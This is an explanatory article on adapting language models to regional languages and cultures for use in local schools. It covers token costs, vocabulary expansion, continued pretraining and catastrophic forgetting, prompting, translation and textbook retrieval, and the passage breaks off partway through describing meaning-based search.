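# Adapting language models to regional languages and cultures, and whether this helps in local schools

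## Why do language models work worse in some languages, and what does localising them mean?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude run on global models, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build for users everywhere. People write to these models in a hundred languages or more, but English supplies far more of the training text than any other language. A pupil who writes in Telugu or Kinyarwanda tends to get weaker answers than one who writes in English, and the answers often take longer and cost more.

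Localising a language model means changing it, or the system around it, to make it work better for one region's language, knowledge, customs or curriculum. Some developers build a regional model for the languages of one country or region, either by training it from scratch or by training an existing model further. Others leave the model as it is and change its instructions, or give it pages from a local textbook along with the question.

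### How a model learns from text

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model works through an enormous quantity of raw text, most of it from the web. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. The model learns grammar, facts and turns of phrase through these adjustments. Languages with little text in the training data are at a disadvantage because few of the adjustments come from them. If Telugu makes up 0.02% of the text, only about one adjustment in 5,000 comes from Telugu.

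Some of what a model learns in English carries over to other languages. In its study of Southeast Asian models, the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, cites research suggesting that multilingual models convert a question into something close to English in their middle layers and turn the answer back into the user's language at the end. This helps them answer questions about photosynthesis, but much less with questions about a state's own history if nobody has written about it in English.

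After pretraining, a model can only continue text, and may well follow a question with more questions. Instruction tuning teaches it to respond to requests by training it on examples paired with good answers. VinAI, a Vietnamese company, pretrained its model PhoGPT on 102 billion tokens (pieces of text) of Vietnamese, then tuned it on instructions with responses and on nearly 300,000 conversations. Many developers also have people judge which of several answers is better and train the model on those judgments, which reflect the judges' own tastes.

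The makers of commercial models rarely publish the language mix of their training text, so the usual substitute is Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of web pages that developers filter into training sets such as Google's C4 and Hugging Face's FineWeb. *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) lists each language's share of the archive in March 2025 alongside its number of speakers. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of models in 30 languages, does the same with a 2026 crawl. In the table below, the rows for Hindi and Telugu use the 2025 figures and the rest use the 2026 figures.

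| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,500+ | 41.06% |
| German | 135 | 5.98% |
| Indonesian | 200 | 1.10% |
| Arabic | 370 | 0.65% |
| Hindi | 609 | 0.20% |
| Tamil | 85 | 0.049% |
| Icelandic | 0.37 | 0.038% |
| Telugu | 96 | 0.02% |
| Tagalog | 80 | 0.010% |
| Kinyarwanda | 13 | 0.003% |

Icelandic, with fewer than 400,000 speakers, has almost as large a share of digital text as Tamil, which has 85 million. Tagalog has little because the Philippine web is largely in English. Researchers therefore call a language low-resource when it has little digital text to train on, however many people speak it.

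The small numbers may be unreliable. Burkert and colleagues warn that the software which identifies languages probably undercounts those in non-Latin scripts. The two counts also disagree about Czech, at 0.10% and 1.15%, and the lower figure looks like a mistake. The archive also differs from the web as a whole. OBDILCI, an observatory of languages on the internet, estimates that English accounts for about 20% of all web pages and Hindi for 3.8%, and Common Crawl acknowledges that its own data has always leaned towards English. If those estimates are roughly right, a lot of the Hindi online never reaches the training sets. The imbalance is even greater in shared datasets. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English-only data makes up 57.4% of the volume of datasets on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and Arabic 0.2%.

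Burkert and colleagues had each model translate 100 English sentences into another language and back, then had three other models score how much of the meaning survived. The scores correlated closely with the logarithm of the language's share of Common Crawl (0.86, where 1 would be a perfect line). This means an increase from 0.003% to 0.03% goes with about the same improvement as one from 3% to 30%, so a modest amount of new text could help a small language a great deal. The correlation doesn't separate the effect of scarce data from that of a language's distance from English. The gap between languages has also been narrowing with successive model releases.

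### Tokens and what they cost

Before a model processes a sentence, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) describes how builders usually make a tokeniser. They start with single bytes, the smallest units of a text file, and merge the two units that most often appear side by side in a large sample of text into a new unit. They repeat this many thousands of times. Common English words become single tokens, but words from a language that is rare in the sample stay in fragments. A single letter of Odia, the official language of the Indian state of Odisha, can break into three tokens because the standard encoding uses three bytes for it and one for an English letter.

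A primary-school maths lesson might include this question: "A farmer harvests 240 kilograms of rice, sells three quarters of it and keeps the rest. How many kilograms does she keep?" In English it takes about 26 tokens, the same as the average English sentence in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026), which compared nine tokenisers on 2,009 sentences and their translations into the languages of India. One was o200k_base, which OpenAI has used since GPT-4o. At the average ratios the paper reports for it, the question would take about 41 tokens in Hindi, 51 in Telugu, 131 in Odia and nearly 360 in Santali, written in its own Ol Chiki script. These are estimates, and a short question can differ widely from the average. One everyday Marathi sentence about going to the market took only six tokens.

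Providers charge by the token, so the bill grows in proportion to the number of tokens. Suppose a tutoring service handles 100,000 chats a month, each using 800 input and 400 output tokens in English (the load Arimbur and colleagues assumed for a customer-support bot). At OpenAI's November 2026 list prices for GPT-5 mini, the service would cost about $100 a month in English and $500 in Odia.

Answers also take longer in languages that need more tokens, because a model writes one token at a time. At 100 tokens a second, an explanation that takes 200 tokens in English is finished in two seconds, while the Odia version needs 1,000 tokens and takes ten.

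Needing more tokens also leaves less room in the model's context window, the limited number of tokens it can take in at once. The pupil's question has to share that space with the conversation so far and any textbook passage. If a chapter takes 10,000 tokens in English, a window of 128,000 holds twelve such chapters in English but only two in Odia. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) counted the tokens in real teaching material, 120 pieces of help for beginners in programming. On the same OpenAI tokeniser, Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English, which shrinks a window of 128,000 to the equivalent of 82,000. The ratio rose to about 4.5 on Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, small open models of the kind that a school with a poor connection might run on its own machine.

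Longer token sequences also make training more expensive. *The Token Tax* (2025) estimates that doubling the tokens quadruples the training cost, assuming cost grows with the square of sequence length. Only part of a model's computation grows that fast, so fourfold is better read as an upper limit.

All of this depends on the tokeniser at least as much as on the language. In *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages*, Churchill and Skiena (2026) examined the tokenisers of ten popular models and found that low-resource languages generally need several times as many tokens as English. Yet the Indian company Sarvam AI built a tokeniser that needs only 1.43 times as many tokens for Odia as for English. At Sarvam's prices, the same tutoring service would cost roughly $38 a month in English and $55 in Odia. Developers can also add tokens for a language to an existing model, which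 is called vocabulary expansion. A better tokeniser makes a model cheaper and faster to use in Odia, but does not by itself make the answers correct. Arimbur and colleagues did not measure answers.

### Four things that localisation can change

Localisation can improve a model's command of a language and its knowledge of the region. It can also make the model's answers better reflect local customs and values, and better fit the curriculum and the local style of teaching. A model can do well in some of these areas and badly in others. For example, a ten-year-old in Odisha might ask, in Odia, for help with a homework question about why farmers do not plough during Raja, a festival in mid-June, just before the rains, when by tradition the earth menstruates and must be left to rest.

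A model may explain something correctly but get the verb endings wrong. This is a failure of proficiency, and smooth prose can hide it. Burkert and colleagues asked linguists in 30 languages for sentences that test difficult points of grammar, then asked models whether each sentence contained an error. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The linguists had picked sentences that other models got wrong, so models should do better on everyday school writing. But the models' mistakes were mostly to accept faulty sentences as correct, so a model checking a pupil's essay may miss errors.

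Another model might write faultless Odia but lack local knowledge, and so wrongly explain that the farmers stop because of the heat. Similarly, Fabro Steibel, who directs the Institute for Technology & Society in Rio de Janeiro, says in *Aligning AI with Culture*, in Communications of the ACM, that a user in Senegal is likely to get an account of the country that comes through the French language and colonial history. His observation isn't backed by measurements, but it is what one would expect if most of the available text about a place comes from outsiders.

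A reply could also get the grammar and the facts right but dismiss the custom as superstition, or explain menstruation in terms that the girl's parents would find crude. This is a problem of customs and values, and it is harder to fix because families in Odisha would not all agree on what is acceptable.

A reply that her parents and grandmother would approve of can still be useless for her homework. The textbook exercise might require five short sentences connecting the festival with the farming year, while the model writes a page and a half. Web text may be a poor guide to what teachers expect. Gupta and colleagues suspect, for instance, that the kind of Czech used in classrooms hardly appears on the internet.

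The question about the farmer's rice is culture-agnostic, because the answer is 60 kilograms everywhere, whereas the one about Raja is culture-specific. To help with the rice question, a model needs decent Odia and the method the class has learnt for fractions, but it doesn't need to know about the festival. A regional model could therefore be much better than a global one on Raja and no better on fractions, and a single overall score for Odia would not show this difference.

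### When regional models appeared

In Southeast Asia, researchers released the first few regional language models between 2020 and 2022. Releases sped up after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and the Carnegie Endowment counts 35 models by the end of 2024. Developers there mostly wanted to serve languages that global models handled badly, rather than compete with OpenAI. In one early test, ChatGPT translated none of thirty English sentences correctly into Sundanese, a language of Indonesia. Many developers also wanted models that reflected the region's own outlook.

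AI Singapore released its model SEA-LION in December 2023. It pretrained the model from scratch partly for a legal reason, to keep copyrighted text out. The training data was 64% English and 13% Southeast Asian languages, compared with less than 0.5% Southeast Asian languages for Meta's LLaMA 2. India's government launched a similar project, BharatGen, in September 2024. According to Communications of the ACM, a quarter of the training text for its first model was in Indian languages, compared with about 0.01% in mainstream models. The 0.01% figure is probably too low, since Hindi alone makes up 0.20% of Common Crawl.

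Most of these groups could not get enough text and computing power to pretrain a model from scratch, so they took an open model from a large company, usually one trained mainly on English, and trained it further.

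## How is a model retrained for a regional language?

Retraining starts from an open model, one whose weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download. The developer collects text in the target language, often adds tokens for it, and then continues next-token training on the new text, a step called continued pretraining. Instruction tuning and preference training usually follow. *In-Place Indic Tokenizer Expansion and Continual Pretraining of Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B* (Benki, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps through continued pretraining in unusual detail, including what went wrong. The team, at the Indian company Gnani.AI, adapted a model of 32 billion weights from the chipmaker NVIDIA to Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu.

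### Collecting and cleaning text

The Gnani.AI team had a pool of about 691 billion tokens in Indian languages, taken from web pages, academic and reference works, and translations. They removed exact copies of documents, then near copies, so that repeated pages would not have extra influence on the model. They then scored each document for length, repetition, boilerplate, safety and how much of it was in the right script. They also used a small language model to compute how probable each document's text was, because very improbable text is often garbled. They used the scores to sort the documents into three tiers. The team gave machine-made translations and rewrites less weight in the first stage of training and left them out of the second, which used only high-quality text.

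Few languages have close to 691 billion tokens of text. In *Outgrowing the Curse of Multilinguality*, Glocker, Kukk and colleagues (2025) found 64 billion tokens of Swedish in one public web collection, 1.24 billion of Swahili, 200 million of Zulu and 75 million of Northern Sámi. A developer can train on a small corpus several times, but earlier research suggests that the benefit drops quickly after about four passes. Glocker and colleagues made at most six passes, which gave them 449 million training tokens for Northern Sámi, still less than 1% of the Swedish total.

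### Adding tokens

Vocabulary expansion is an optional step that cuts running costs. Benki and colleagues took the merging procedure that had produced the original tokeniser and continued it on text in their eight languages, which added 32,000 tokens to the existing 131,072. This reduced the average number of tokens per word from 3.55 to 2.18. Simply registering frequent strings as new tokens worked less well, reducing the average to 2.48.

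They also adjusted the sample used for the merging, giving a larger share to languages whose words still split into many tokens. Malayalam's share rose from 12.5% to 18.7%, and Hindi's fell from 12.5% to 7.0%. People who type these languages in Latin letters gain less from these changes. A Tamil word averages 2.31 tokens in Tamil script and 5.96 in Latin letters.

Extra tokens can't help if the tokeniser has already split the words they are meant to cover. Many tokenisers split text by a fixed rule before any merging starts, and the rule in Llama 3 and Qwen3 treats only letters as parts of a word. Nepali and Hindi use the Devanagari script, whose vowel signs are classed as marks, not letters, in Unicode, so the rule starts a new piece at every vowel sign and no merge can join text across these splits. Chaudhary (2026), in *Merge-Based Vocabulary Extension Stalls at the Pre-Tokenizer*, gives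 the example of *nepālko sarkār* ("government of Nepal"), two words that always make at least six pieces.

When a tokenizer's rule for splitting text separates vowel signs from their letters, Nepali text needs at least 2.2 times as many tokens as its English translation, however many tokens a developer adds to the vocabulary. Ten published vocabulary expansions, covering six scripts, had ended within 4% of the limits set by this rule. After Chaudhary changed the rule to keep vowel signs attached to their letters, adding 32,000 tokens brought Nepali down to 1.01 times the English count.

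Each new token also needs starting values. A model stores a list of numbers for every token, its embedding, which it looks up when it reads the token. Many models keep a second list, the output embedding, for scoring the token as a candidate for the next word. The usual solution is to average the embeddings of the old pieces. If the old tokeniser cut *vidyalaya*, a Hindi word for school, into four pieces, the new token would start at

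new embedding = (piece 1 + piece 2 + piece 3 + piece 4) / 4

Joshi, Vaidya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Initialization Loss*, compared more than twenty ways of setting these values for 25,600 new Hindi tokens on the same NVIDIA model. The default in a widely used software library starts every new token near the average of the entire vocabulary. A refined method starts each token from the average of its pieces, rescaling the input embeddings to the typical size of existing Hindi ones and giving longer pieces more weight in the output embeddings. After 500 training steps, the model scored 57.0% on a multiple-choice test in Hindi with the refined method and 32.0% with the default, but by 3,500 steps the gap had shrunk to 6.4 points. A trial of 50 steps, about 0.42 billion tokens, was a good guide to which method would do best, whereas the model's loss before any training was a poor one.

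Benki and colleagues trained only the new embeddings on about 3 billion tokens before training the rest of the model. In an early run, English scores fell almost to chance even though the training loss looked normal. The cause was weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks the model's weights slightly at each step. It was also shrinking the old embeddings, which the team had meant to keep fixed. Over 8,000 steps, these had changed by about 4%. The team fixed this by restoring the old values after every step.

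It is less clear whether vocabulary expansion also makes a model more capable. Joshi and colleagues trained their expanded model on about 50 billion tokens, half of them Hindi. It scored 63.8% on the Hindi test, compared with 63.6% for the model with its original vocabulary, while using 35.9% fewer tokens and finishing the evaluation 24.5% faster. In Chaudhary's much smaller runs, with one gigabyte each of Nepali and English, both models predicted Nepali text best with the original tokeniser.

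However, *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), the technical report on a recent version of AI Singapore's model, reports that poor tokenisation limited what continued pretraining could do for Tamil and Burmese, although training text was available. A developer with a gigabyte of text should probably leave the vocabulary alone unless running costs matter more than quality. With tens of billions of tokens, the case for expanding it is much stronger.

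### Continued pretraining and the language mix

For each token in the training text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and grows as the probability falls. Continued pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss over a mix of languages. For Basque and English, the quantity to minimise is

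total loss = *w* × (average loss on Basque) + (1 − *w*) × (average loss on English)

In practice, the mixing weight *w* is the share of training tokens that come from Basque. At 0.8, four in every five tokens are Basque. A higher weight gives the model more practice in Basque but less of the English that helps it keep its earlier abilities. Researchers call this reuse of old material "replay".

The weight also determines how many times the model trains on the same text. A run of 10 billion tokens at a weight of 0.8 needs 8 billion tokens of Basque, so with only 4.7 billion available, the model would go through them about 1.7 times. For a language with very little text, raising the weight soon means repeating the same pages.

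Benki and colleagues tested a training mix of 55% English and 45% Indian languages on 120 billion tokens. Scores on a multiple-choice test rose by 14.4 points in Kannada and 12.4 in Tamil, but fell by 1.8 in Hindi, which had started far ahead, and by 1.7 in English. Raising the Indian share to 60% brought no further gain overall. For the main run, they planned to make Telugu 16% of the Indian text, Tamil 15% and Hindi only 12%.

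They also compared four learning rates, which set the size of each adjustment. The highest, 0.0001, gave the best predictions on held-out text, but most of that text was in Indian languages, so this test could not show the damage to English. They chose a rate one tenth as large, which preserved English best.

The full run used 1.27 trillion tokens and about 35,000 hours of computing on NVIDIA's H200 chips. Spread across 256 chips, that is just under six days. If an H200 rents for $3 an hour, the run costs about $105,000, not counting failed runs and salaries.

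After the first two stages, the model's average score on the Indian-language test had risen from 40.6% to 53.5%. Its score on MMLU, a broad English exam, fell from 78.5% to 75.1%, and on a harder version of MMLU from 64.8% to 55.4%. Even its score on a test of Indian culture fell, from 84.2% to 80.8%. The team didn't run the same training with the old tokeniser, so we can't tell from their results how much the new tokens contributed.

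### Instruction tuning and preference training

Instruction tuning applies the same next-token loss to pairs of requests and good answers. Pairs written by native speakers will be closest to what local users ask. However, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* that for many languages such data doesn't exist or costs too much, and that machine-translated English examples don't work consistently.

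Translated examples also keep the content of the English originals. A model tuned on translated requests might explain Thanksgiving in decent Odia but have had no training on questions about Raja, a festival in Odisha. Synthetic examples, which a larger model writes directly in the target language, can cover local topics cheaply, but they pass on that model's mistakes in grammar and local fact.

Some developers avoid the problem by starting from a model that already follows instructions in English and training it on raw text in the new language. This is risky because raw text lacks the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's in the tuning conversations, so training on it pulls the model away from the format in which it learnt to answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues tried this with OLMo 2, an open model of 7 billion weights, on 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic,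 Hausa and Igbo. Ordinary training lowered the model's scores on English chat and instruction tests by an average of 34.1%. A model trained with one of the methods they compared answered in a mix of English and Igbo when asked in English about looking after a wooden table.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers to the same request. One common method, direct preference optimisation, raises the probability of the answer a judge preferred relative to the one the judge rejected, and limits how far the model moves from its starting point. In another, the developer trains a second model to predict the judges' scores, then uses reinforcement learning. The main model writes several answers, the second model scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

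Because the model picks up its judges' tastes, the developer of a regional model needs judges who know what local teachers want.

### Catastrophic forgetting in Basque

Each of these stages can damage what the model could already do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025), from the University of the Basque Country, demonstrates this most clearly. The experiment used Llama 2 7B, a Meta model whose original training data contained less than 0.005% Basque. One run trained it only on a Basque corpus of 4.7 billion tokens, and another added English as a fifth of the mix. Each run took 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each on 32 NVIDIA A100 chips.

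They then gave the models multiple-choice tests written in Basque, covering trivia, language proficiency, exams and reading. Guessing would score 25.6%. They also gave some versions school-level maths problems that people had translated from English into Basque. The table shows these results and several attempted remedies. The pattern test, which uses no Basque, comes up again below.

| Training of Llama 2 7B | Perplexity on Basque text (lower is better) | Basque tests (%) | Pattern test (%) | Maths (%) |
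|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.64 | 27.43 | 44.67 | 2.40 |
| Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.14 | 43.43 | 9.60 |
| Basque only | 3.58 | 28.89 | 20.12 | 1.86 |
| Basque only, learning rate cut to a half | 8.76 | 27.98 | 26.43 | – |
| Basque only, learning rate cut to a tenth | 8.29 | 27.42 | 29.43 | – |
| Basque only, LoRA | 3.68 | 28.03 | 39.61 | – |
| Basque only, weight averaging | 2.98 | 34.89 | 42.66 | 5.60 |
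| English in the first tenth of steps only | 3.08 | 35.12 | 42.94 | – |

Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, which makes it easier to interpret. A perplexity of 3.58 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 3.58 equally likely tokens. The Basque-only model had learnt Basque nearly as well as the mixed model, as measured by perplexity, and both were far better than the original. Yet the Basque-only model hardly beat guessing on the tests, even though it had seen more Basque than the mixed model, which was also trained on English. Its maths score was no better than before training. The mixed model scored higher, at 9.6%, but that is still too low to be useful to a pupil.

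#### Why perplexity hid the damage

Elhady and colleagues measured perplexity on Basque text held back from the same corpus, so it shows how well a model predicts ordinary Basque prose. Most of the tests instead give the model five worked examples and then a question with lettered options, which it must answer with a letter. To do this, the model has to work out the task from the examples, an ability called in-context learning, which Llama 2 had acquired during its original, mostly English training.

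The researchers built the pattern test to check that ability separately from any language. The model sees rows such as "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79" and has to complete a new row with its largest number. When the model was trained on Basque alone, its scores fell almost to zero in the first few steps and never fully recovered. A model rarely needs this skill to predict Basque prose, so losing it hardly affects perplexity on prose.

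The researchers then measured perplexity on the answer letters in the tests. When the training data included no English, it rose sharply during those same early steps. Perplexity could have revealed the problem, but only if measured on the right text. The gap in test scores opened at around step 3,000, long after the harm was done.

The Basque-only model's weights also moved further from their starting values in the first ten steps than the mixed model's did in all 10,000. The sudden change of language seems to cause large early adjustments that overwrite existing abilities, and mixing in English makes the change less abrupt. That would explain why including English in only the first 1,000 steps worked as well as including it throughout.

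#### What the simple remedies did

Lowering the learning rate, which makes each adjustment smaller, did not prevent the damage. At a tenth of the original rate, the model learnt much less Basque and still lost a third of its pattern score. Benki and colleagues did preserve English by lowering the rate, but their training mix included English, so a low rate probably works only in combination with replay.

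LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. A table of weights *W* becomes *W* + *AB*, where *A* and *B* are two much thinner tables. With LoRA, the model kept most of its pattern ability, scoring 39.6%, but its score on the Basque tests barely changed. Elhady and colleagues suggest that LoRA kept the model too close to its original state to learn the language properly.

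Weight averaging seems to be the best remedy that uses no English. After each step, the program replaces the new weights with a blend of 92% of the previous weights and 8% of the new ones. The resulting model did as well as the mixed one on the Basque tests, but not in maths. However, under the published formula, blending after every step is the same as cutting each adjustment to 8% of its size, so this run should have failed like the one with a tenth of the learning rate. The program may have differed from the formula, and the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it. The best interval between blends also varied from language to language.

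The harm from leaving out English depends on the starting model. Llama 2 13B scored 7.3 points lower on the Basque tests when retrained without English than with it, although its perplexity was slightly better. The gap was 3.4 points for Gemma 2 9B and only 0.9 for Llama 3.1 8B. These two models already handled Basque fairly well, which made the change of language less abrupt. Today's open models cover even more languages, so large gaps are now most likely in languages they have hardly seen.

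### Newer ways to limit forgetting

Replay uses computing time on English, and it works best with text like the model's original training data, which most companies don't release. Several groups have looked for other ways to keep a model from forgetting what it had learned.

#### Enlarging the model first

A small model may forget because it has too few weights to hold another language. Glocker and colleagues tested this by enlarging a model from 180 million weights to 572 million before adapting it. Their method doubles the width of each layer by filling the larger table of weights with four copies of the old one, each with its values halved. The larger model then produces the same output as the small one, and a little random noise lets the copies diverge during later training.

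In tests on twelve languages, larger models trained on the same text usually predicted long passages better, but they were hardly better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A small model is apparently large enough to learn grammar. Training the enlarged model on more English first helped for Northern Sámi, Shona and Zulu, because there was too little text in those languages to train the new weights well.

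Enlarging the models that learnt all twelve languages together reduced their loss of English but did not prevent it. The experiments took 17,258 hours on A100 chips in total. Nobody knows yet whether the results hold for models fifty times larger. An enlarged model also needs more computation for every answer.

#### Protecting selected weights

Yamaguchi and colleagues' method, source-shielded updates, freezes the weights that matter most for English. They run 500 English examples through the model and score each weight by multiplying its size by the strength of the signals that reach it. They add up the scores for each column of a weight table, freeze the half of the columns with the highest totals, and train the rest on raw text in the new language. When they froze scattered individual weights instead of whole columns, the model lost far more of its ability to follow instructions.

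With 200 million tokens per language, the 7-billion-weight model lost 3.4% of its performance on English tasks, compared with 20.3% after ordinary training. On a programming test, it lost 10.4%, compared with 49.7%. A variant of LoRA also caused little forgetting, but it often brought no improvement in the model's performance in the new language.

Shielding didn't impair learning of the new languages, but all the adapted models remained weak in them. Reading comprehension scores rose from 33.4% to 40.3%, slightly more than with ordinary training, on a test where guessing scores 25%. The method still worked with 20 million tokens of Igbo, which makes it one of the few options for a language with almost no digital text. Developers can also choose how much of the model to freeze: above about 60% it keeps more of its English, and below 40% it learns more of the new language.

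#### Slowing the output embeddings

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced a large part of the forgetting to the way training changes token scores. Each time the model predicts a token, training raises the score of the correct token and slightly lowers the scores of all the others. During training on Korean, the score of an English word that never appears in the text can therefore only fall.

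Each push is tiny, but Adam, the standard program for adjusting weights, magnifies it. Adam divides the recent average adjustment by its typical size plus a small constant:

step = learning rate × average adjustment / (typical size + ε)

When the pushes are tiny but always in the same direction, the top and bottom of the fraction shrink together, so the step stays close to full size. The constant ε in the bottom of the fraction is normally 0.00000001, which is too small to prevent this. Han and colleagues raised it to 0.0001 for the output embeddings only, so that tiny pushes there produce tiny steps.

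This one-line change removed between 39% and 68% of the forgetting in seven models, without old data or extra computing. The models had 410 million to 12 billion weights, and each was trained on 40 million tokens of Korean. An eighth, smaller model broke down at its usual learning rate. On one model, combining the change with 1% replay removed 80% of the forgetting. Developers can also estimate the risk of forgetting before training by counting how many of the tokens common in the old text are rare in the new text.

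The finding complicates using LoRA with an expanded vocabulary. LoRA normally leaves the output embeddings frozen, but those for new tokens must be trained. When Han and colleagues unfroze the output embeddings during LoRA training, forgetting rose 23-fold on one model, and the larger ε removed 91% of it.

Their main results measure forgetting by loss on English, code and maths text rather than by task scores, a weakness that the Basque experiments make obvious. Their only check with ability tests used different settings, and maths text instead of Korean.

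Pethkar, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory as a Markov Matrix*, go further and train only the embeddings of new tokens. They model a new token as a mixture of existing ones and find that the number of examples needed to learn it grows in proportion to the number of tokens in the mixture. They report little or no forgetting in tests with Spanish, German and Arabic. The approach suits adding new words to a language the model already handles, but it seems less promising where the model also has to learn the grammar.

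#### Rewarding meaning

Next-token training penalises a good paraphrase because its words differ from those of the example. In *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) suspected that this rigidity causes much of the forgetting. They adapted Qwen3-4B, a Chinese model with 4 billion weights, to Tibetan. After brief ordinary tuning on 5,000 examples, the model wrote eight answers to each request. A separate program converted each answer and the reference answer into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then scored how closely they matched. The training rewarded close matches and answers that didn't mix languages.

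After training on about 90,000 more pairs of Tibetan and Chinese sentences, the reinforcement-learning model scored 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, while a model with ordinary tuning on the same data scored 41.8. But its translations were worse. They overlapped less with the reference translations (0.45 against 0.60 on a standard measure). Paraphrasing could explain this, but a language model acting as judge also preferred the ordinary model's translations, by 59% to 34%. For writing headlines, with about 16,000 examples, the judge preferred the reinforcement-learning model by 51% to 35%, and the two models kept about the same level of Chinese ability.

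It isn't certain that the reward for meaning made the difference. The ordinary tuning used a learning rate 40 times higher and went through the data three times instead of once. The model trained with the reward may have kept some of its Chinese just because its training changed it less.

#### Merging models

Model merging combines the weights of finished models. The simplest form averages the original and the adapted model, weight by weight:

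merged = (1 − *a*) × original + *a* × adapted

A value of *a* near 1 keeps more of the new language, and one near 0 keeps more of the old abilities. Another form of merging uses a base model that has a chat version. The developer trains the base model on the new language, works out how each weight changed, and adds those changes to the chat version. In principle, this gives a chat model in the new language without instruction examples in that language. Merging needs no further text and almost no computing, so it is easy to try.

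Merging has given disappointing results for chat models. Yamaguchi, who had used merging in earlier work, concludes with colleagues that both forms largely fail to prevent forgetting and leave chat and instruction-following much weaker. Han and colleagues found that averaging recovers old abilities only by losing some of the new learning. When they tried to undo the drift in the output embeddings after training, they recovered less than 5% of what the model had forgotten. The embeddings had also picked up changes during training that compensated for the drift, so removing the drift alone left those changes unbalanced. Prevention during training is therefore more likely to work than repair. A developer who wants to prevent forgetting needs to test the old abilities from the first few hundred steps, before the damage shows up in exam scores.

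## How can a model be localised without retraining it?

Developers can localise a model by changing the text that goes into it. They can add instructions, worked examples or pages from a textbook, or translate the pupil's question. Because the weights stay the same, the model doesn't lose anything it learned in training. This works even with commercial models whose weights nobody outside the company can download. When the syllabus changes, the developer only has to replace a file.

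### Instructions and worked examples

A system prompt is an instruction that the model receives at the start of every conversation. A primary school in Odisha might use one to make the model answer in short Odia sentences that a ten-year-old can read, use the textbook's method for fractions, and offer a hint before the solution.

The instruction can also name a region. *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7* (2026), an entry to a contest on everyday knowledge in different cultures, compared a bare multiple-choice prompt with one that began "You are answering a multiple-choice question for someone living in", followed by the region's name. Naming the region specifies whose customs the question is about but adds no knowledge of them, so a model trained on no text about Raja still won't be able to explain why the farmers stop ploughing.

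Longer instructions can spell out official rules. Vietnam's education ministry requires lesson plans to set objectives for knowledge, competencies and qualities, and to organise classroom activities in four steps. Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectED*, wrote these rules into prompt templates for each stage of planning. A teacher approves each stage before the next begins. In their tests, the templates did better than a free-form prompt to the same model.

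Worked examples show the model what a good answer looks like, which is often easier than describing it. In *BengaliMCQ*, Surzo, Kabir and colleagues (2026) gave Google's Gemini 3.1 whole chapters of Bengali textbooks and 1,000 multiple-choice questions from past public exams. The model answered 57.2% correctly with instructions alone and 68.4% with a few worked examples. Prompting it to reason step by step brought the score to 71.9%. But examples lengthen every request, which adds the most cost in languages such as Odia.

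### Translating the question and the answer

Another option is to translate the pupil's question into English, let the model answer in English and translate the answer back. This suits the question about the farmer's rice, because the model reasons in the language it handles best. The question about Raja is riskier, because the festival's name in Latin letters looks the same as the word for a king. The model could explain why nobody ploughs during a king's reign, and the pupil would get a wrong answer in fluent Odia.

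In *MSQA*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 1,064 questions about local culture, which native speakers wrote from local sources in 11 languages. Translating the questions into English raised the score only slightly, from 21.1 to 25.5. The team could find direct English evidence for only 43 of the 913 questions that weren't originally in English.

Translating back can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. In SemEval-2026 Task 7, the contest mentioned above, a team called LocuPrompt answered short questions in English and then translated the answers. The organisers' paper, *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), reports scores for both versions. On questions about Taiwan, the team scored 51.2% in English and 29.2% in Mandarin. The loss was about 3 points in Irish, and there was none in Basque. Answers had to match the expected words almost exactly,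 so a local reader might have accepted some of the translations marked wrong.

LocuPrompt still beat GPT-4.1, which answered directly in the local language, by 8.6 points in Basque and 7.8 in Irish, but it was 25.6 points behind in Bulgarian. The team used different models for different places, so we can't attribute these gaps to translation alone, but translation looks most useful for languages that the model writes badly.

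### Looking up the answer in a textbook

Retrieval gives the model relevant passages along with the question. For example, if a pupil asks in Odia, "Why do farmers not plough during Raja?", the model could be given the paragraph from her textbook explaining that in Odisha the earth rests during Raja, so nobody digs the soil until the festival is over.

The developer first splits the book into passages. If the passages are too short, one might include the fact that the earth rests but not when. If they are too long, a few useful sentences get lost among irrelevant ones. Surzo and colleagues split their books at paragraph breaks and recorded each passage's chapter and heading.

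Keyword search then looks for passages that share words with the question. The usual method, BM25, adds points for each shared word. Rare words add more points, each repetition of a word adds fewer, and long passages get no advantage. A paragraph about ploughs and bullocks mentions both farmers and ploughing, so it might rank above the one about the festival.

Meaning-based search can correct this. A small model called an embedder converts the question and each passage into lists of several hundred numbers, *q* and *p*, and the program compares their directions:

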